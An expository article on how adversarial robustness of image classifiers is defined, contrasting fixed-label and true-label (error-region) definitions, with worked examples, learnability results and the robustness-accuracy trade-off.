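# Defining Adversarial Robustness by the True Label

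## What is an adversarial example, and what does the usual definition assume?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually by a small amount, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a network recognises a photograph correctly but fails on an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly on such inputs. To measure it, researchers need the correct answer for the altered input. They usually take it from the original, assuming that a slightly altered picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda. Some researchers have proposed instead comparing the model's answer with the altered input's true label, the class to which that input really belongs. The two methods give different scores only if an alteration can change the input's true class, which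 depends on how much alteration a test allows and how the test measures alteration.

### Classifiers, test sets and perturbations

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A computer stores a greyscale image as one number per pixel, so a classifier for handwritten digits takes the 784 numbers of a 28-by-28 image and returns a digit from 0 to 9. Research on adversarial examples often uses three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

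Developers train an image classifier on one part of a dataset and check it on another part, the test set. Each test image has a recorded label, and the model's clean accuracy is the share of test images for which its answer matches that label. This method assumes that training and test images are independent draws from the same source. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that security work cannot rely on this assumption, because an attacker can search for one unusual input that causes an error and send it repeatedly.

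A perturbation is the change made to the original input. If x is the list of pixel values and δ the list of changes, the altered input is x + δ. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and searched for the smallest δ that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. In one set of photographs, all recognised correctly beforehand, the changes made the network label every one "ostrich". Random noise did much less damage. A network still classified about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, whereas targeted changes less than a tenth the size brought accuracy to zero.

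### How to measure a change

A test needs a defined set of allowed changes, called the perturbation set. It often includes every change that keeps the input within a fixed distance of the original. That distance is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

Three measures of distance are common. Suppose a four-pixel picture is altered from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.0), so that the pixels change by 0, +0.3, −0.4 and 0. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, here 0.4. L2 is the straight-line distance, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. L0 is the number of pixels changed, here 2. The choice of measure affects which alterations are allowed. An L∞ limit of 0.4, for example, also allows all four pixels to change by 0.4, which gives an L2 distance of 0.8.

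None of these numbers tracks meaning very closely. Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST under each measure, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s, and set them beside a 4 covered in random noise:

| Pair | Changed entries (L0) | Straight line (L2) | Largest pixel change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7, closest by L0 | 63 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, closest by L2 | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
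| A 4 and a 9, closest by L∞ | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 under noise | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is further from its clean original in straight-line distance (L2) than one of the 4s is from a 9. Only L∞, the largest change to any pixel, makes the noisy copy closer to the original than any different digit is. This is only one example of noise, and Goodfellow acknowledges that L0 and L1 (the sum of all the changes) can do better elsewhere, but it helps explain why so much work on images uses L∞.

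### Scoring a model

With a budget fixed, the usual measure is the robust error of a classifier f:

$$\text{robust error}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

An input x and its recorded label y come from the data source, D. The model scores 1 if it gives an answer other than y to any altered version of x within distance ε, and 0 otherwise. The robust error is the average score over all draws (𝔼 denotes this average), and robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. The score reflects the worst case for each input, so a model that fails on one altered version in a million scores the same on that input as a model that fails on all of them.

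Nobody can try every altered version of an input, and computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers bound it from two sides (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). An attack searches for a δ that works. If the search fails, a better one might still succeed, so attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certification method proves, for a given input, that no allowed change alters the model's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines *certified accuracy* as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The two bounds can be close. For one small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, certified accuracy is 32.24% and accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the exact value lies between them.

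The standard way to make a model more robust is adversarial training, which means training it on inputs altered to make it fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this with little compute by using a one-step attack. For each pixel, they computed which direction of change would raise the model's training loss (a smooth measure of how wrong it is), and moved the pixel by ε in that direction. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with many small ones, pulling the image back inside the budget whenever a step left it. They described the procedure as two nested problems that use the same label y. The inner problem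 is to find the δ that makes the loss largest, and the outer problem is to adjust the model to make that largest loss small.

Croce and colleagues compare such models in RobustBench by running AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10 the L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. An ordinary model on the RobustBench list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The model of Mądry and colleagues reaches a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the top entry reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, because a stronger attack can lower them. The model that Bunzel (2026) names as the most robust in *VanillaBench* scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard ranks it second because an attack adapted to it lowers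 its score to 73.10%.

### The premise inside the formula

In the robust-error formula, the perturbation δ varies while the label y stays fixed. The model must return the label recorded for the original image on every altered image in the perturbation set. This fixed-label definition measures correctness only if no allowed change alters the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Croce and colleagues also state it, taking their budgets from earlier work, where the thresholds were "chosen such that the true label should stay the same".

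The assumption that small changes preserve an image's true label is as old as the field. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to withstand such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later in the paper, they wrote more cautiously that imperceptibly tiny changes do not *normally* change the class. Both statements hold for their own images. The average distortion in the ostrich set was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, which is too small to make anyone relabel an image. A recent theory paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still introduces adversarial examples through pairs of images that seem identical to the human eye.

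Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason based on the precision of image files rather than on eyesight. An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so if every pixel changes by less than that, a classifier's answer should not change, at least where the classes are well separated. Their ImageNet demonstration stayed at about that level, with ε = 0.007. Their MNIST experiments used 0.25, about 64 brightness steps, which file precision cannot justify. The paper justifies this larger change differently, in a footnote. MNIST pixels are nearly all 0 ("no ink") or 1 ("ink"), and a change of 0.25 turns them into 0.25 and 0.75 at worst. A reader can still tell these values apart, and people do read such images without difficulty.

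That second argument is sound for one dataset and one value of ε, but the formula allows any ε. Researchers also have a reason to raise ε. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning from a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", which avoids having to ask people about each new image. Goodfellow later concluded that ε should be as large as possible while still preserving classes, since a larger ε tests the model on more of the space of possible images. He called the result a toy game for basic research. A researcher who follows this advice needs a way to tell when ε has become large enough to change an image's true class.

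### Two standards of correctness

Saying that a label has changed requires a standard other than the recorded label. Tramèr and colleagues use a labelling oracle, an idealised source that returns the true label of any input or reports that the input has none. A digit oracle returns 7 for a clear handwritten 7, 9 if an added stroke turns it into a 9, and "no digit" for a page of static. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build the same idea into a textbook definition. Their ground-truth classifier returns one value for pandas, another for wombats, and zero for images that show neither. An altered image counts as an adversarial example only if it belongs to the same class as the original and that class is not zero, so someone has to check these conditions instead of assuming them.

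The second standard is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class given the process that generates the data. Suppose machines A and B cut equal numbers of rods, averaging 10 mm and 12 mm respectively, with the same bell-shaped spread. The best rule for identifying the machine from length alone is to answer A below 11 mm and B above. A rod of 11.2 mm probably came from B, but A cuts a few that long, so even the best rule misclassifies some rods that an oracle would get right. The Bayes-optimal classifier also covers fewer inputs than an oracle. Petersen and Zech note that a panda photograph with noise added is no longer an ordinary photograph, and the process that generates photographs may never produce it. If it never does, the Bayes-optimal classifier is undefined for that image, even though a person can still classify it.

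### How the premise fails

Altering an image can change the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, fewer than a third of the 63 that separate the closest pair in Goodfellow's table. Distances between images in a collection are therefore a poor guide to how much alteration is safe, because an altered image does not have to match anything in the collection. Some robust models classify both the original and the altered image as a 3. Under the fixed-label definition, this is a success, and classifying the altered image as a 5 would be a failure.

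Measured by largest pixel change, the closest 4 and 9 differ by 0.76, so the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each. A budget of 0.4 puts that image in both perturbation sets. The formula then requires a classifier to label it 4 when the test starts from the 4 and 9 when it starts from the 9, which is impossible. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at this budget, ε = 0.4, which means that the model provably returns the recorded label for 87% of test images under any allowed change. The proof does not show that the changed image is still the same digit.

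The other possibility is that the altered input has no right answer. At a budget of 0.5, larger than the usual 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST, every image can become the same uniform grey square, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. A labelling oracle would return no digit for this square, but a classifier that has to name a digit gives it some answer, say 8. Every test image of any other digit then counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of 8s in the test set, roughly one in ten.

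## Which label should the model's answer be compared with?

Suppose a model answers 3 for a handwritten 3 and also for a copy that has been altered into a 5. Its answer on the copy matches its earlier answer and the label recorded for the original, but not the digit the copy now shows. Whether this counts as a success depends on which of the three a researcher compares the answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of an adversarial example they found in the literature by this choice.

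### Three definitions

Let f(x) be the model's answer on an input x, c(x) the true label of x, x′ an altered version of x, and B(x) the perturbation set around x for a budget of ε. The prediction-change definition compares f(x′) with f(x), so it needs no true label. The corrupted-instance definition compares f(x′) with c(x), the original's true label. The error-region definition compares f(x′) with c(x′), the altered input's own true label. It is named after the set of inputs on which the model is wrong, because a successful attacker moves x into that set.

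Each definition gives a risk, which is the probability that a random input has at least one altered version on which the attack succeeds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Prediction-change risk}&=\Pr_x\left[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ f(x')\neq f(x)\right]\\
\text{Corrupted-instance risk}&=\Pr_x\left[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ f(x')\neq c(x)\right]\\
\text{Error-region risk}&=\Pr_x\left[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ f(x')\neq c(x')\right]
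\end{aligned}
$$

When the attacker's budget is zero, corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk both equal the ordinary error rate, and prediction-change risk is zero. For each definition, Diochnos and colleagues also measure robustness as the average distance an attacker must move an input before the attack succeeds.

They trace the prediction-change definition to Szegedy and colleagues, and the corrupted-instance definition to work including that of Mądry and colleagues, whose formula for robust error holds the label y fixed. The corrupted-instance definition is therefore the same as the fixed-label definition, unless the original input's recorded label is wrong. Certified accuracy is also a fixed-label measure, because it relies on the recorded label.

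The three definitions agree when two conditions hold. The first is that the model classifies the original correctly, so that f(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance therefore compare f(x′) with the same label. The second is the usual assumption that no allowed change alters the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x), which makes corrupted instance and error region equivalent. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity". Both conditions are plausible for a correctly classified photograph and changes too small to see, but neither holds in general.

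### A rule on a line

A one-dimensional example shows how much the definitions can differ. A number x is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Its true label is positive if x is at least 0 and negative otherwise, and the attacker can move x by at most 0.1. The table gives scores for three rules.

| Rule | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from 0 upward (the truth) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
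| Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| Positive from 0.3 upward | 15% | 10% | 20% | 25% |

The true rule is never wrong, before or after an attack. But an attacker can push any x between −0.1 and 0.1 across zero, and the rule then correctly changes its answer. These inputs make up 0.2 of a range of length 2, which gives the 10% under both prediction change and corrupted instance.

The rule "always positive" never changes its answer, so its prediction-change risk is zero, lower than the true rule's. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, rejected prediction change as a measure of a whole network because a network that always gives the same wrong answer satisfies it. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the rule fails on every negative input, which is half of all inputs. Under the error-region definition, it also fails on the 5% of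 inputs between 0 and 0.1, because the attacker can move them below zero, where "positive" is wrong.

Corrupted-instance risk ranks the three rules sensibly here, although it counts some of the true rule's correct answers as errors. With other data it can reverse the order. Suppose the truth and budget stay the same, but half of all inputs are at −0.5 and the other half at 0.05. The true rule now has a corrupted-instance risk of 50%, because an attacker can move every input at 0.05 to the negative side. A rule that answers "positive" from −0.2 upward has a corrupted-instance risk of zero. But this rule is wrong on inputs between −0.2 and 0, so an attacker can make it fail by moving an input from 0.05 to −0.05. Its error-region risk is therefore 50%, while the true rule's is zero.

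Pydi and Jog (2022) state in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the two classes do not overlap and are at least 2ε apart. In the uniform example the classes touch at the point 0, so no rule can reach zero risk. The closest 4 and 9 in MNIST are also too close together at a budget of 0.4.

### Rules about bits

Diochnos and colleagues applied all three definitions to a standard problem in learning theory. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the attacker can flip bits. A monotone conjunction is a rule that answers "yes" if every bit on a particular list is 1 and "no" otherwise. One such rule gives the true labels, and the learner has to find it.

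Suppose the learned rule lists 40 bits and the true rule lists 4. In a random input, about half of the 40 bits are 0, and the attacker has to flip all of these 0s to change the learned rule's output from "no" to "yes". Prediction-change robustness is exactly 40/2 + 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 20 flips. Error-region robustness is at most one more than the length of the shorter list, so at most 5 flips. If the 4 true bits are among the 40, it is closer to 2. The attacker changes any 0s among the 4 bits to 1s, which makes the right answer "yes". The learned rule still outputs "no", because about half of the other 36 bits on its list are 0. Corrupted-instance robustness is between 10 and 40.5 flips, so it too depends on the longer list.

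This can happen with an ordinary learning algorithm. FIND-S starts with a list of every bit and removes any bit that is 0 in an example labelled "yes". The team ran it on 100-bit inputs with 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each length of the true list. When the true list had at most 8 bits, FIND-S always found it. When it had 20 or more, the training data almost never contained a "yes" example, because only about one random input in a million has a 1 in all 20 listed bits. FIND-S then kept all 100 bits. Its ordinary error was below 0.01%, and its robustness was about 50 flips under both prediction change and corrupted instance. Under error region, its robustness was about half the length of the true list, or roughly 10 flips for a 20-bit list.

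With a second algorithm, which never lists more than eight bits, the three measures were nearly equal for true lists of 20 bits or more. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the learner and the problem. Random bits are also very different from photographs, and Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their results, including the limits they prove for every classifier in this setting, do not cover images.

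### Adversarial examples and over-robustness

Error-region risk combines several kinds of mistake. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, isolated one of them. They replaced the labelling oracle with a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision. In their definition, a change δ within the budget is adversarial for a model f if it meets three conditions:

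1. f(x) = g(x): the model is right about the original.
2. g(x + δ) = g(x): the reference classifier puts the altered input in the same class as the original.
3. f(x + δ) ≠ g(x): the model does not.

The second condition excludes the 3 that has become a 5. The first leaves ordinary mistakes to the ordinary error rate. The risk built on these conditions is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq g(x)\}\Big)\right]$$

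Because of the subtraction, an input that the model already gets wrong adds nothing to the adversarial risk. Suggala and colleagues therefore train a model to minimise the ordinary risk plus a multiple of the adversarial risk, and they use the definition to dispute that making a model more robust must make it less accurate. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but treats an input that the model already gets wrong as having an adversarial change of size zero.

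A constant rule such as "always positive" has no adversarial examples under the definition of Suggala and colleagues. To meet the first condition it must be right about the original, and it then cannot change its answer to meet the third. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, pointed this out and defined the mirror image of an adversarial example. They were studying networks that classify the nodes of a graph, but the definition works for any input. An altered input x′ is an over-robust example if

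1. f(x) = g(x): the model is right about the original.
2. g(x′) ≠ g(x): the reference classifier changes its answer.
3. f(x′) = g(x): the model keeps its answer.

Suppose there are two classes, the model is right about the original, and the reference classifier always returns the true label. Every altered input then falls into one of four cells:

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
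|---|---|---|
| The true label stays the same | Correct | Adversarial example |
| The true label changes | Over-robust example | Correct |

The two cells marked as errors make up exactly the part of the error region that an attacker can reach from x. The model's answer and the true label are equal at x, and because there are only two classes, they are still equal if neither changes or if both do. They differ only if exactly one of them changes, which gives an adversarial example if it is the model's answer and an over-robust example if it is the true label.

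The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count every cell in the right-hand column as a failure, including the one where the true label changes and the model correctly changes its answer to match. Neither definition counts over-robust examples as failures.

The rule "positive from 0.3 upward" has an error-region risk of 25%, which is the sum of three parts. Inputs from 0 to 0.3, which the rule already labels wrongly, contribute 15%. Inputs from 0.3 to 0.4 contribute 5% because they have adversarial examples: the attacker can push them below 0.3, where they are still truly positive but the rule labels them negative. Inputs from −0.1 to 0 contribute another 5% because they have over-robust examples: the attacker can push them above zero, where the true label becomes positive but the rule still labels them negative. In other problems the last two parts can overlap, because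 one input can have altered versions of both kinds. The risk of 55% for "always positive" consists of 50% ordinary error and 5% over-robustness, with no adversarial examples.

Gosch and colleagues give a further reason to measure both adversarial and over-robust examples, because each kind covers only one edge of the region where the rule disagrees with the truth. Here that region runs from 0 to 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 who starts from correctly classified positives can reach only the part above 0.2, which yields adversarial examples. Starting from negatives, the attacker can reach only the part below 0.1, which yields over-robust examples.

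With more than two classes, the model can be wrong even when its answer and the true label both change. If a 3 becomes a 5 and the model's answer goes from 3 to 8, the model is wrong, but the image is neither an adversarial example as Suggala and colleagues define it nor an over-robust one. Diochnos and colleagues describe a "strong" definition, which requires the answer to differ from both the old and the new true label, and they attribute it to Suggala and colleagues. The attribution is accurate for the two-class problems that Suggala and colleagues analyse, apart from the separate treatment of initial mistakes. It is inaccurate for ten digits, because the answer 8 counts under the strong definition, while Suggala and colleagues require the true label to stay the same.

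An altered input may also have no true label, like the uniform grey square in the MNIST example. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, allows "no label" as a value of the true-label function and defines an adversarial example as an input crafted to make a model answer incorrectly. Read literally, this definition makes any digit a wrong answer for the grey square. By contrast, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* never counts a change as adversarial if it takes the input outside the domain, because nobody requires the classifier to label such inputs.

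### What a learner can achieve under each definition

The choice of definition also affects whether a learner can find a robust rule from examples. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions that match those above under other names. The "ball" is the perturbation set. "Exact in the ball" requires the model to match the truth at every point of the ball, and corresponds to error region. "Constant in the ball" requires the model to return the original's label at every point, and corresponds to corrupted instance.

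They use the standard probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, in which a learner receives random examples with their true labels and must, with high probability, return a rule with small error. They call learning efficient if the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially with the number of input bits and the precision and confidence required. Learning is distribution-free if the learner succeeds for every input distribution.

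Gourdeau and colleagues argue against constant in the ball using parity rules. A parity rule labels an input by whether the number of 1s among a fixed list of its bits is odd or even. Flipping any bit on the list reverses the true label. If the attacker can flip even one bit, the true rule therefore fails on every input under constant in the ball, so its risk is 100%, compared with zero under exact in the ball. They prefer exact in the ball because they want an attack to count only where the model and the truth differ.

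Under that definition a perfect rule always exists, but the learner may be unable to find it. If the true rule is either "answer with bit 1" or "answer with bit 2", and the two bits are equal in every input the learner will ever see, the learner cannot tell which rule is true, however many examples it gets. This does no harm in ordinary learning, because both rules are always right. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree, and any answer the learner's rule gives there contradicts one of them. The learner's risk is therefore at least 50% for at least one of the two possible true rules. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to show that efficient distribution-free learning is impossible against a single flipped bit, except for trivial classes with at most two rules that disagree on every input.

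Restricting the distribution helps to a limited extent. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random bits, efficient robust learning is possible if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and impossible if it grows faster. The reason is similar to what happened to FIND-S. Suppose the true list could be either of two lists of 40 bits each, with no bit in common. A random input satisfies a given list with a probability of about one in a trillion, so a realistic training set contains only "no" examples and fits both lists. An attacker with 20 flips can satisfy a given list from about half of all inputs, usually while the other list still gives "no". A learner that cannot tell which list is the true one must fail on many of these altered inputs.

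The learner lacks the true labels of inputs outside the training data. If it can request the label of any input, monotone conjunctions become easy to learn. It starts from the string of all 1s, sets one bit at a time to 0, and checks whether the label is still "yes". After n queries, it has identified every variable in the conjunction and can label every input correctly.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, asked how much of this help is necessary. Letting the learner ask for labels only near its training examples does not raise the logarithmic limit for conjunctions on uniformly random bits. They then considered a more powerful oracle, which checks whether a rule submitted by the learner matches the truth everywhere within a given distance of a training example and returns a counterexample if it does not. If that distance is smaller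 than the attacker's budget, distribution-free robust learning remains impossible for many kinds of rule. If it equals the budget, they give algorithms that succeed, including one for conjunctions. They suggest that an adversary that can generate inputs the model truly gets wrong could replace this oracle, which would make the procedure a form of adversarial training with true labels.

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) found a similar obstacle for continuous inputs. When the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution in n dimensions and a flat boundary separates the two classes, ordinary learning needs a number of examples polynomial in n. Robust learning under the error-region definition can need exponentially many, even if the attacker's changes are small compared with the length of the input. In high dimensions, almost every input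 is close to any region of moderate size, so the learner has to make its region of error extremely small to keep attackers from reaching it.

Results for the fixed-label definition look much more favourable. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) showed that, when some rule in the class has no robust error, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how rich a class is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The best earlier bound was exponential in this dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, for any perturbation sets known to the learner and even when no rule in the class is perfect.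 Both methods train many robust rules on random parts of the data and take a majority vote.

These theorems do not contradict the impossibility results. One labelled example gives the learner the required answer for the entire perturbation set under the fixed-label definition, but for only one point under the error-region definition. The fixed-label guarantee is also relative to the best rule in the class, which may be poor. If the true label is the parity of uniformly random bits and the adversary may flip one bit, every input has a neighbour with the opposite true label. Each lies in the other's perturbation set, so no rule can return the required answer throughout both sets. The lowest possible fixed-label risk is therefore 50%, which "always even" achieves, and the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri guarantees only a rule about as good as that. The true parity rule has a fixed-label risk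 of 100%, because flipping any bit changes its answer.

Some difficulties arise under either definition. Gourdeau and colleagues take a problem that is computationally hard to learn, repeat each input bit many times and append the correct label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit. An attacker can flip that bit, so a robust learner has to solve the hard problem from the repeated bits. This is true whether its answers must match the true label of the altered input or that of the original input.

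### The case for the fixed label

The main argument for the fixed-label definition is that it requires no new labels. A researcher can check an answer with just the model and the label already recorded for the original input. The error-region definition requires a label for every altered input, so an attack that tries 100 altered versions of each of 10,000 test images would need a million labels. Wang and colleagues call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" and use the original's label instead. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines all three measures but leaves error region out of its analysis because the true class is usually inaccessible outside the training set.

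Keeping the label fixed also makes attacks easy to run. The standard attack searches for the change to the input that most raises the model's loss, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still describes it as common. Because the label y stays constant during the search, the attacker can follow the slope of a known function. If the correct label could change during the search, the attacker would need to know where it changes.

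This advantage concerns only labels. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that when inputs are real numbers, it is unclear how to evaluate either definition exactly, because both involve infinitely many altered inputs. Another advantage they mention is that the fixed label still makes sense when no rule determines the labels, for example when identical inputs can carry different labels. Error region, as they define it, requires a true label for every possible input.

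For some tasks, the right answer is the original input's label. Suppose water damages an envelope and a 3 in the postcode now looks like a 5. The postal service wants the digit that the sender wrote, so 3 is the right answer even though every reader would say 5. Diochnos and colleagues call this situation "corrupted instance", in which the classifier receives a damaged copy and must recover the original's label. The risk then measures both how much information the damage can destroy and how good the classifier is, so even an ideal classifier can have a positive risk. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which still uses the 2018 taxonomy, makes the same point about ideal classifiers.

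The 2022 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues recommends the constant-in-the-ball definition for problems in which the classes are well separated, and the exact-in-the-ball definition for problems in which many inputs are close to the true boundary. Gourdeau's 2023 thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, describes exact in the ball as much less studied than constant in the ball.

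Diochnos and colleagues accept the fixed label for estimating robustness when true labels are unavailable, but they still define robustness by error region. If every altered version of an input has the same true label as the original, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions give the same result for that input. The estimated risk can therefore differ from the error-region risk by at most the share of inputs whose true label an attacker can change within the budget. In the example with x uniform from −1 to 1, that share is 10%, and the two risks differ by 10, 5 and 5 percentage points for the three rules in the table.

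This share depends on the data and the perturbation set but not on the model, so one estimate would work for every model tested on the same data with the same budget. It is presumably close to zero for changes too small to see, where using the fixed label introduces little error. It could be large for an MNIST budget of 0.4, and estimating it requires the true labels of altered images.

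## Does robustness still cost accuracy when true labels are used?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, and the loss grows with the training budget. In *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster forms of adversarial training, the clean accuracy of one method, N-FGSM, on CIFAR-10 falls from 87.40% with a budget of 4/255 to 79.05% at 8/255 and 61.20% at 16/255. Researchers disagree about why. The loss may be unavoidable, or the data and training methods may not be good enough. Some of it may also come from the fixed-label definition, which penalises a model for changing its answer when the true label has changed.

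### A task with a provable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it with whole datasets. If a shortage of data were the only problem, the harm should shrink as the data grow. They therefore looked for a cause in the classification task itself, and constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

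Each input in this task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

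The attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. Shifting each weak feature by that amount against the label moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average of the weak features points to the wrong class more than 99% of the time. The first feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. Under attack, a classifier that uses only the weak features therefore drops from above 99% accuracy to below 1%, while one that uses only the first feature stays at 95%.

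Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier in this setting with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19% for a classifier that is 99% accurate and at most 76% for one that is 96% accurate.

These figures follow because most attacked inputs look like some clean inputs of the other class. After an attack, 95% of inputs of class +1 have a first feature of +1 and weak features centred on −η. Clean inputs of class −1 have the same pattern in the 5% of cases in which their first feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of those cases, so it must usually answer −1 for this pattern. That answer is wrong for attacked inputs of class +1, so the classifier can be right on at most a fifth of the 95% that have the pattern, or 19% of attacked inputs.

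More data cannot help, because the bound applies even to the Bayes-optimal classifier. Tsipras and colleagues considered the objection that people seem both accurate and robust. They replied that people do worse than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

### How the fixed label can favour a worse rule

Suggala and colleagues replied that the apparent trade-off comes from the definition of robustness. To see how this can happen, let x be uniform from −1 to 1, with a true label that is positive only between 0 and 0.05, and let the attacker move x by up to 0.1.

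| Rule | Ordinary error | Fixed-label robust error | Adversarial risk when the true label must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Always negative | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

An attacker can push any x between −0.1 and 0.15 into or out of the positive interval. These inputs cover a length of 0.25 in a range of length 2, so the true rule has a fixed-label robust error of 12.5%, even though it classifies every altered input correctly. "Always negative" fails only on the positives, which are 2.5% of inputs. Anyone who minimises fixed-label robust error will therefore choose "always negative", which never detects a positive, over the true rule.

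Suggala and colleagues' definition allows the attacker only changes that preserve the true label. The true rule then makes no errors, ordinary or adversarial. "Always negative" has no adversarial examples either, but its ordinary error is still 2.5%, so the true rule is better no matter how heavily adversarial risk is weighted.

Their first theorem extends this result to any data distribution. If the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal, then among all possible classifiers, every one that minimises ordinary risk plus λ times adversarial risk is also Bayes-optimal, for any λ of zero or more.

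The proof compares two classifiers. The first always agrees with the reference classifier. An allowed attack doesn't change the reference classifier's answer, so it doesn't change this classifier's answer either, and the adversarial risk is zero. The second gives a non-optimal answer on some set of inputs with positive probability. Its ordinary risk is higher and its adversarial risk is at least zero, so its total risk is higher. Suggala and colleagues prove the same result for the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors, provided that the probability of each class stays at least some fixed distance from one half.

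### When the fixed label does no harm

The constraint on the attacker is unnecessary if no input is close to the true boundary. Let h(x) be the answer of a Bayes-optimal rule. The margin condition is

$$\Pr\left[\exists\,x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ h(x')\neq h(x)\right]=0$$

This is the usual assumption that no allowed change alters the true label, with the Bayes-optimal answer as the true label. Under this assumption, the minimisers remain Bayes-optimal without the constraint, and also when the recorded label replaces the reference classifier's answer (Suggala and colleagues, Theorems 2 and 3). With λ = 1, the objective is then the usual one for adversarial training.

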